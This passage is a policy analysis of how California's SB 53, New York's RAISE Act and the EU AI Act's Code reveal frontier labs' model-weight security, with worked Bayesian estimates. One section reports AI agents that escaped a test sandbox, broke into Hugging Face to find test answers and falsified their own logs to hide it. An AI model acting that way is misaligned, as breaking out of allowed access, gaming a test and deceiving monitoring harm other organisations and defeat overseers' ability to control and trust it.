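The Code's reporting duty covers "serious incidents", a term that the AI Act already defines, and the glossary gives the Act's definition priority over any competing one. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
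- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Theft without further harm doesn't clearly fit the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The closest category is serious harm to property, but the thief leaves the original file intact, and it is unclear whether losing a secret counts. Copying a file from a storage server may not be an incident "of an AI system" either, since the thief doesn't have to run the model. Recital 115, part of the Act's official explanation of its rules, describes the duty to report as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and a break-in by spies is neither development nor use.

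The better reading of the Code is that a signatory has to report the theft, because the Code expressly names exfiltration and defines it to include theft by outsiders. The Code is also meant to be read in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. But the duty is less certain than the five-day rule makes it look. A signatory's lawyer could argue that the rule only sets a deadline for thefts that already count as serious incidents, for example because the thief used the model to shut down a hospital. The rule would still have an effect under that reading, because a report on a breach that seriously harmed property would be due in five days instead of the usual 15.

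A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has a stronger case for not reporting. Article 55 of the Act still requires it to report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it never agreed to the Code's list of breaches. The Commission could settle the matter with guidance, but the draft guidance on serious incidents it published that September covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the duty on providers of general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

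### Deadlines, contents and recipients

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the company | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
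| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | No separate rule |
| First report covers | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and any link to internal use | The same | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model's role and the response |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved; a final one within 60 days after that |
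| Recipient | OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Access through public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act |
| Aggregate report | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | None required |

Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 May that someone has stolen its weights, and learns on 1 November that the thief used the model in an attack that injured one person. On the broad reading of the Code, the company's first report to the AI Office is due by 6 May. It would have no duty to tell New York or California for the six months before it learned of the injury. Its reports would then be due by 4 November in New York and 16 November in California.

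The 24-hour rule doesn't fill that gap. It applies only when a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, but a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has led to death or injury. Read literally, the rule doesn't apply if a company learns that thieves are about to use its model in a deadly attack but haven't yet hurt anyone. Such a company would presumably call the police anyway.

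The states' incident-reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, including the well-funded start-up that doesn't have to publish a framework because it has no revenue. But the start-up would face no civil penalty for failing to report, because only large frontier developers do.

A report's contents matter as much as its deadline, because measuring the security gap requires knowing how the thief got in. The states ask for a "short and plain statement". Under the Code, a signatory's final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form from November 2025 whose fields are based on the Code's list. The American frameworks lack a fixed format like this. An official could use a completed form to identify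 the missing control, and then check whether other companies have it.

Failed attacks would also be informative, but no regime systematically collects reports of them. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory has to include patterns in near misses only when it is already reporting a serious incident and can reasonably assume that the two are connected. Nobody outside the company therefore learns how many attacks it stopped, a number that would help distinguish strong defences from a lack of attackers.

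Companies send California their reports confidentially, through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even these recipients may get redacted versions. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

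### A theft that nobody notices

In the first case, which is hypothetical, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a model that a lab uses only internally, and keeps the copy for its own researchers. The lab doesn't notice, so it files no report anywhere. Stricter deadlines wouldn't change this, because all of the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident.

If the lab discovers the theft a year later, it still doesn't have to report it in California or New York unless someone has died or been injured. Under the broad reading of the Code, it must tell the AI Office within five days.

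### The July 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at hacking in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

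At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, which reported the remark, added that the law didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. Nobody was known to have died or been injured, so only the fourth category, deception, could have applied.

California's AI law excludes deceptive behaviour during a safety evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it uses it to partly explain why the law didn't cover the incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic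 risk, because the incident injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

Arnold and Llerena also wrote in July that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs to hide it. This looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger by September than when OES gave its view, although the condition about catastrophic risk was still in doubt. New York's law has the same wording but wasn't yet in force.

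The Code fits these incidents better than it fits a theft, because its list of breaches includes cyberattacks that a signatory's model leads to. OpenAI's test was also part of developing or using a model, while a spy's break-in is not. Some doubt remains about whether the damage to Hugging Face counts as serious harm to property under the Act.

The public learned of this episode from Hugging Face, which detected the break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. When spies copy a lab's weights, no other company has a break-in to detect. The public is therefore less likely to hear about stolen weights than about a model's attack on another company.

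The July incidents led to several calls for broader reporting, but none has changed the four categories. One call came from OpenAI itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, state officials recommended that California expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same month, Ziosi (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

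### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Cathedral said their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

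This intrusion falls outside the states' first category because nobody reached the weights, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the kinds of harm in the other three. It probably also falls outside the Code, where the test is whether the signatory's own model led to the breach. That could change if Cathedral's agents ran on one of Anthropic's models. Ordinary data breach laws may require a company to notify customers after such an intrusion, but a notice about exposed contact details wouldn't describe how the company protects its weights.

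The intrusion is still evidence about Anthropic's security, because a private firm with far less money than an intelligence service got into systems Anthropic would have wanted to keep it out of. But a company can protect its weights much better than its customer records, so the intrusion doesn't show which attackers could steal a model. It also doesn't show that the weights were safe, since an attacker who didn't reach them may not have tried very hard.

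| Case | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| State steals weights, company never notices | No report | No report |
| State steals weights, company notices, nobody hurt | No duty | Report within 5 days, on the broad reading |
| July 2026 incidents | No duty, according to OES; arguable under the deception category | Probably a report within 5 days |
| October 2026 intrusion | No duty | Probably no duty |

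### What silence is worth

In most years, readers will see no report of a theft. That is reassuring only if a theft would probably have produced one. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone steals a company's weights. Call the chance that a theft leads to a report that year *r*, and assume that companies never report thefts that didn't happen. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

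Chance of a theft, given no report = 0.10 × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × *r*)

Under the states' rules, *r* might be 0.5 percent, assuming companies notice half of all thefts within the year and one in a hundred of those has led to a known death or injury. Over 10,000 such years, there would be 1,000 thefts and five reports. Of the 9,995 years without a report, 995 would include a theft. The absence of a report therefore lowers the estimated chance of a theft only slightly, from 10 percent to about 9.95 percent.

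If companies had to report every theft they noticed, *r* would be 50 percent. There would be 500 reports and 9,500 years without one. A theft would have occurred in 500 of those 9,500 years, so the absence of a report would lower the estimated chance of a theft that year to about 5.3 percent.

| Share of thefts the company notices | Estimate after silence, if only thefts that cause death or injury count | Estimate after silence, if every noticed theft counts |
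|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | 9.09% |
| 50% | 9.95% | 5.26% |
| 90% | 9.92% | 1.10% |

Under the narrow rule, better detection makes almost no difference. Even if the company noticed every theft, an absence of reports would only lower the estimate to 9.91 percent. Under the broad rule, how much an absence of reports lowers the estimate depends almost entirely on detection. Two companies with equally clean records could belong in different rows of the table, and the one with worse monitoring could more easily keep its record clean.

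A lack of reports also tells us less about theft by states, the attackers who matter most for the security gap, because companies are probably less likely to notice it. Suppose the 10 percent chance of theft consists of a 2 percent chance of theft by criminals, which the company would notice 80 percent of the time, and an 8 percent chance of theft by a state, which it would notice 10 percent of the time. After a year without a report under the broad rule, the chance that criminals stole the weights falls to 0.4 percent, but the chance that a state did falls only to 7.4 percent. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, which suggests that a low detection rate for states is realistic.

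### Who can learn from silence

If a signatory follows the broad reading, the AI Office can lower its estimate to 5.3 percent after a year without a report. Because the AI Office keeps reports confidential, the public can't tell whether any were filed, so the public's estimate stays at about 10 percent unless someone leaks a report or the company discloses the theft.

In California, confidentiality deprives the public of less information, because OES can't learn much from an absence of reports either. It would receive a report of a theft only in the rare case that the theft had led to death or injury, so its own estimate would be about 9.95 percent. That estimate also assumes companies comply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

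The aggregate reports will give outsiders a little information. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor reports with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. New York's first report is due a year later and can also recommend changes to the law. Neither law requires a separate figure for each of the four categories, so if a report counts two incidents, readers may not be able to tell whether either involved stolen weights.

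If OES reports no incidents, that will be only slightly reassuring. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen that year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41.0 percent before the OES report and 40.8 percent after it.

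## Checking whether the claims are true

Since a lack of incident reports reveals so little, outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies write about their own security. Suppose a company writes in its framework that no more than 40 people can read the raw weights. A reader can't count the accounts with access, but an employee, a regulator or an auditor might be able to. How much to trust the claim depends on who can check it and what happens to the company if they find that the real number is 300.

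### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also can't make such a statement about whether they have implemented or comply with their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act has the same two rules.

Neither rule is limited to the documents that the laws require. The first could cover a claim about security in a blog post, an interview or a voluntary policy, if protecting weights counts as managing catastrophic risk. It probably does, because California's definition of that risk includes the "storage" of a model. A company like Anthropic may be free to drop a promise it made only in a voluntary policy, but it risks breaking the law if it misdescribes its current security in that policy.

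Both states make an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Say the head of security counts 38 accounts and approves the sentence about 40 people, then discovers a forgotten backup server that 200 engineers can read. The sentence was false but made in good faith, and it was probably reasonable if the count was careful. A company that never counted would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable, so the exception gives companies some reason to check before they publish.

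The exception covers only statements. A large frontier developer must also comply with its own framework, and that duty has no exception for honest mistakes. The company with the forgotten server may therefore have broken its 40-person limit even if it can't be punished for what it said.

### Penalties, and who can seek them

| Law | Who acts | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | False statements, missing documents or incident reports, breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
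| RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| RAISE Act, ownership statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services, after a hearing | Failing to file, or to correct false information | $1,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3 percent of yearly sales |

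As with incident reports, smaller frontier developers must obey the rule on false statements but face no civil penalty for breaking it.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of sales, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or 3 percent. New York's limits were once $10 million and $30 million, ten times their current level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state law explains how to count violations, so the total penalty is uncertain. If a limit allows 40 people to have access and 60 have it for 100 days, a court could find one violation or 100.

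Customers, rivals and researchers can't sue under either state's law. Someone who doubts the company's number can write to the attorney general. Both acts leave other laws in place, so that person could perhaps sue under a different one, such as a law against deceptive advertising.

If the attorney general does investigate, the company's duty to keep redacted text for five years could help. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the access logs that would show who could read the weights. If it deletes those logs after 90 days, an investigator in 2029 could learn what the company promised in 2027 but might be unable to check whether it kept the promise.

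### Why liability makes claims both credible and vague

If 35 people can read the weights at one company and 300 can at another, the first can publish a 40-person limit on access with little risk, but the second would risk a penalty and a scandal. A reader who sees that limit in a company's framework therefore has some reason to think the company resembles the first.

That reasoning works only if somebody might catch the lie. If the attorney general had a 5 percent chance of discovering it, the expected fine would be at most $50,000 for a single violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity probably deters such a company more than the fine does.

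Liability also gives an honest company a reason to word its claims vaguely. If it publishes a limit of 40 people with access, it could be liable for adding one more during a busy training run, and it gets no legal reward for publishing a number. New York's "in detail" requirement encourages companies to be more specific, but nobody knows yet how strictly the state will enforce it.

The ban on false statements will probably result in fewer precise claims, with the remaining ones deserving more trust. To tell which claims benefit, a reader can ask what fact would make each one false. OpenAI's statement that it uses multi-party approval would be false if one person could access the weights alone. It is hard to think of a fact that would make "we take a layered approach to security" false, so the ban does not make that statement more believable.

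### Employees who know the real number

The company's own engineers are the people most likely to know that 300 colleagues can read the weights. SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", which it defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

For this purpose, the law uses its wider definition of an incident, which also covers thefts that cause only property damage or loss. An engineer who guards the weights is much more clearly responsible for the risk of a costly theft than for the risk of a deadly one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* therefore argues that a broad reading could cover any employee with some responsibility for information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, and a court may have to decide between the two.

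A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem, but the law doesn't list journalists. Older California law protects all other employees who report a violation of any law, including SB 53, to the government.

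How useful this is depends on what the company promised. If its framework sets a limit of 40 and the real number is 300, any employee can report a violation. If the framework only promises to "limit access", there may be no violation to report. The engineer would then have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the poor security created a danger arising from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer might have such cause if, for example, the model could help someone make a biological weapon. But they would have to reason from the poor security to a theft, a weapon and an attack, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and uncertain bar will discourage people from reporting.

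A large frontier developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It has to give whoever made a report monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation.

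Outsiders learn almost nothing directly from this channel. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 1 January 2027 the attorney general sends the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. However, a report about weight security could lead to a lawsuit, and the public would hear about the lawsuit.

### Did California narrow the protection too far?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this to employees in particular roles. It also reports that the final law cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped any mention of third-party audits, and removed a duty to report code theft that caused no physical harm. Removing that duty may have done the most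 to make security harder to measure.

Several early supporters told the San Francisco Public Press that they were disappointed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, replied that protecting too many people would let some of them abuse the rules, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it broke new ground by protecting reports of unsafe but legal practices. That is new for AI, but the newspaper pointed out that aviation, car and railway laws have protected such reports for years. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, by Luskin (2025), also criticises the rules but credits the law for its internal channels and for making companies tell staff about their rights. *More on SB 53* argues, against most of these critics, that California already protected whistleblowers well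 and that the additions have serious side-effects.

Winshell's article goes too far in suggesting that employees are protected only after someone has been hurt or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. An employee who reports that the company lied about its 40-person limit is protected even if no one has died. The criticism that California's SB 53 doesn't protect contractors is stronger. AI companies often hire contractors to test their systems by attacking them, and these people may know better than anyone how easy it is to get in. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law protects both employees and contractors who report danger to public health or safety.

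### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can question developers without waiting for a tip. In August 2026 it asked some of the most advanced developers about their security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the main concern was how they stop people or AI from stealing their models. A company that ignores the first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. No American state has the power to routinely ask companies how they prevent model theft.

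A company's answer is still only its own report. If the answer isn't enough to judge whether the company complies with the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to source code, to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for all the kinds of access that the company's employees have, and more. Officials with that access could count the accounts for themselves.

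It is less clear whether they could stage a mock theft. The rules don't mention one, and the access must fit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could argue that Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity and that attacking the servers is a good way to test it. A company could reply that the power covers only the evaluation of models, and that a data centre's security isn't part of a model.

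Checking also creates some security risk. The Commission can make a company switch off any logging that would trace the evaluators' access, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This stops the company from watching what the evaluators test, but it also means a spy who stole an evaluator's login would leave less of a trail. The Commission must consider an outside expert's security before appointing them, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

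Staffing also limits these checks. Only 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and they have many subjects to cover besides theft. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports them, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it decide where to look.

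As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations that summer. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. In this case, the first known of its kind, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which could ask for more, judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

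The investigations may fail because of the AI Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. They also concern models getting out rather than people breaking in, which is how theft usually happens. Some defences, such as limits on outgoing data, help against both, so officials may still learn something about theft.

The public might learn some of it too. The Commission must normally protect trade secrets, but it can publish information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure and gives its reasons.

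### Should SB 53 have required verification?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but a poor model for a federal law. The group says that companies must keep their commitments, but that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which would catch only fairly egregious cases. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard and lets a company discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. California's own working group had written before the law passed that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary".

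One reason to leave verification to a later law is political. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) recounts how Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits, and how the lighter SB 53 won over some of that bill's opponents. If SB 53 had required audits, it might have been vetoed too. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that states can update their laws fairly easily, so it objects mainly to copying SB 53 at the federal level. Illinois added an audit requirement within a year of SB 53's signing, so waiting has worked to some extent.

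But California's law does little to lead to audits. Its yearly recommendations, which Tran describes as a way for the rules to adapt, only have to address which models and developers the law covers. The law doesn't require anyone to recommend a way to check what the developers write.

There was also a practical reason to wait, since few people know how to audit a frontier lab thoroughly. That is a good argument against requiring a deep audit in 2025, but a much weaker one against requiring somebody to count the accounts on a server, which ordinary security auditors have done for decades.

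### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more thorough check. Independent experts would get secure access to a company's private information, verify its claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine four kinds of risk, including information security, which covers model theft.

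Under this proposal, auditors would also compare a company's practice with its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. They could then report that a company's security was poor even if it had kept its vague promises, whereas Illinois's audit duty lets a company pass by doing the little it promised.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that describe how confident an auditor can be. The last column of the table applies them to the invented 40-person limit.

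| Level | Status | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally | Relies heavily on what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | The list the company supplied for one server has no more than 40 names |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of the company | The server's own records show no more than 40 accounts, and so do those of other known copies |
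| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Takes still less for granted | The limit holds even where the company's records are incomplete |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | There is no hidden copy that hundreds of people can read |

The private information can include the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors get more access when the audit is wider or at a higher level.

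These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, which describe how strong a company's defences are. AAL-1 to AAL-4 describe how sure the auditor is, so a reader needs to know both levels. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is at SL2. A company could advertise "SL4, verified by independent auditors" based on an AAL-1 audit that relied mostly on what the company told the auditors.

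Audit results also go out of date. A count of 38 accounts in March doesn't show how many there are in June. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes quickly. An access list suits automatic monitoring because software could alert the auditor as soon as a forty-first account appears.

One harder problem is that a spy could bribe an auditor who knows how a lab guards its weights, so under the proposal only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive details, and only on the company's premises. Another problem is that a company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting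 firms in the United States. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### A control that exists and a control that works

Even an honest audit may not show whether a security control would stop a thief. When auditors attest to a control, they confirm only that the company has it and uses it as described.

| Claim | Attesting that the control exists | Testing whether it stops an attacker |
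|---|---|---|
| No more than 40 people can read the weights | Count the accounts | Try to read the weights from a forty-first |
| Two people must approve access | Check a sample of past approvals for two names | Try to get in with one approval, or by tricking the second person |
| Weights can leave only slowly | Read the settings on the network | Try to smuggle out a large dummy file |
| Staff report attempts at bribery | Check that staff had the training | Offer a few of them a fake bribe and see who reports it |

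Attestation is good at finding common mistakes, but it is likely to miss the rare exceptions that an attacker looks for. Suppose a company grants access 1,000 times in a year and the second approval is missing in 50 cases. An auditor who checks 25 cases at random has about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one case lacks the second approval, the chance falls to 2.5 percent, and that one case may be the spy's.

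Tests find exceptions better, though they show most about attackers roughly as capable as the testers. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3, and hires a team of ten experienced professionals that would break into an SL2 company 80 percent of the time and an SL3 company 20 percent of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the company is at SL3 rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the choice were instead between SL4 and SL5, the same team might fail 99 percent of the time against the first and 99.9 percent against the second. A failed attack would then raise the chance that the company is at SL5 from 50 to only 50.2 percent.

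Nobody will spend a billion dollars on a thousand people to test one lab, but a company can give a small team some of the advantages a state would have. It can let the testers start with an employee's login, a badge for the data centre or the plans of the network, assuming that a foreign intelligence service would get these through bribery or given enough time. If the team still can't get the weights out, this shows that the inner defences held against those testers with that head start, but it doesn't show what a state could do with techniques the testers don't know.

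## Estimating the gap from the documents, with a worked example

Anyone who wants a figure for a lab's security gap has to build it from documents that the lab wrote for other purposes. An invented company, Firm C, shows how far those documents go. It sells access to a frontier model and earns $12 billion a year, so the state laws treat it as a large frontier developer. It has also signed the EU Code. Its framework, published in October 2026, has this passage on security:

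*We protect our unreleased model weights against organised criminal groups. We do not claim to withstand top-priority operations by states. In 2026 an independent firm reviewed our security.*

Firm C hasn't published the review. It lists twelve controls, sorted here by the route they protect:

| Route | Controls Firm C lists |
|---|---|
| Software | Weights stored only on servers; multifactor logins; encryption in storage; encryption in transit; access logs; two-person approval for copying; an interface for running the model without reading the weights; yearly attack tests |
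| Buildings | Badge entry; cameras |
| Staff | Background checks; security training |

### From the claim to a level

The conversion is easy when a company uses RAND's levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that might substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Firm C named attackers instead of a level, so a reader has to match them to RAND's classes.

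Firm C disclaims protection against top-priority state operations, which rules out SL5. It doesn't mention standard state operations, which involve about a hundred people and $10 million and which SL4 should stop. A company that could stop those would probably want its customers to know. But RAND's SL4 measures include keeping details of the security system secret, so SL4 remains possible.

The bottom of the range is SL2, even if everything in the framework is true, because SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates and Firm C promised only to stop criminal groups. Eight of Firm C's twelve controls are for software. Background checks and security training probably won't stop an engineer who has taken a bribe, and two-person approval won't either if the engineer knows a way around it.

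The public range is therefore SL2 to SL4, and the gap depends on the attacker:

- Top-priority state operation, which needs SL5: 5 − 4 = 1 level to 5 − 2 = 3 levels
- Standard state operation, which needs SL4: 4 − 4 = 0 levels to 4 − 2 = 2 levels

The public can tell that Firm C has a security gap against a state's best effort, but not whether it has one against an ordinary foreign intelligence operation.

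These figures also depend on how strictly the reader defines each level. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, requires a 95 percent chance of preventing the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing the weights in under two months. If Firm C would stop 85 percent of criminal gangs and dishonest employees, it would meet RAND's looser definition of SL3, which only requires that a system be likely to stop them, but not Dean's.

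Dean also shows how much one number can affect a rating. In December 2024 he thought Google might be at level 3 for weights, but he put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, largely because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at these two companies worked with the weights in their daily research. If the true number had been 50, he would have lost his main reason for choosing level 2. Firm C doesn't publish how many of its employees work with the weights.

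### What OES and the AI Office would conclude

OES can't make a better estimate than the public can, because Firm C's confidential summaries don't have to cover theft, and Firm C doesn't have to report a theft that hurt nobody.

The AI Office can do better, because it has Firm C's Model Report. Suppose the report's Security Goal covers insiders and a ten-person criminal operation, but no states. Suppose also that the report describes 31 measures, including regular inspections of the firm's data centres, but none that uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

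That omission rules out SL4, because RAND's benchmarks for SL4 require a hardware limit. The Model Report has to be complete, so leaving a control out of it, unlike leaving one out of the public list, is close to admitting that Firm C doesn't have it.

The AI Office's range is therefore SL2 to SL3. SL2 remains possible because officials have read descriptions of the staff controls but haven't seen whether those controls would stop a bribed engineer. The gap is 2 to 3 levels against a top-priority state operation and 1 to 2 against a standard one. So the AI Office knows that Firm C falls short against a standard state operation, which the public can't establish.

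All of this assumes RAND's benchmarks are roughly right. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that even the full list of SL5 measures may be insufficient. If so, a firm with every measure on the list could still have a gap.

### The fact that would help most

Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Firm C is at SL2, a 50 percent chance that it is at SL3 and a 10 percent chance that it is at SL4. These probabilities are invented, but they let us compare missing facts. This person's best guess is SL3, which has a 50 percent chance of being right.

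If Firm C revealed whether it could stop standard state operations, and the answer was reliable, the reader would know whether it was at SL4. The chance of guessing the firm's level correctly would rise to 60 percent on average.

The findings of the unpublished review could be more informative. Suppose the reviewers were ten professionals who tried to break in through the software, the buildings and the staff. As in the earlier example, say they would get into an SL2 company 80 percent of the time, an SL3 company 20 percent of the time and an SL4 company 1 percent of the time.

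| Result | Chance of this result | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result published | – | 40% | 50% | 10% | SL3 |
| Reviewers got in | 42% | 76% | 24% | under 1% | SL2 |
| Reviewers failed | 58% | 14% | 69% | 17% | SL3 |

If the reader knew the result, their best guess would be right 72 percent of the time on average. So of these two missing facts, the review would narrow the estimate more. But this is true only if the reviewers tried to break in. If they only checked that Firm C had written policies, their report would barely change the reader's estimate, and the reader can't tell from Firm C's sentence about an "independent firm" which kind of review it was.

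The AI Office may already have the report, since the Code calls for firms to share available outside reviews with it as far as confidentiality allows. A member of the public can only ask Firm C to publish the review's scope and result. Neither would help a thief much if Firm C had already fixed whatever the reviewers found.

### If Firm C has overstated its security

So far, the estimate has assumed that Firm C's documents are accurate. Suppose now that its real level is one lower than they suggest. This could happen without Firm C lying, since it may write that it stores weights only on servers, unaware that a researcher copied them to a laptop for a project and forgot about the copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines.

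| Reader | Gap to SL5 if the documents are right | Gap if they overstate by one level | Gap if the reader can't tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 to 3 levels | 2 to 4 levels | 1 to 4 levels |
| OES | 1 to 3 levels | 2 to 4 levels | 1 to 4 levels |
| AI Office | 2 to 3 levels | 3 to 4 levels | 2 to 4 levels |

The last column is discouraging for the public, because a gap of 1 to 4 levels means that Firm C could be anywhere from SL1 to SL4. The framework rules out only the level that Firm C itself said it hasn't reached. Some of the remaining levels are much less likely than others, and a company with Firm C's list of controls probably isn't at SL1. But that is a judgement about how honest and careful companies tend to be, and it doesn't come from the documents.

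The AI Office's advantage over the public also shrinks once officials allow for overstatement. Its range is half as wide as the public's if the documents are right, but two thirds as wide with that allowance. Longer descriptions from the same company don't protect officials if the company is wrong about its own security.

### What SL5 would cost

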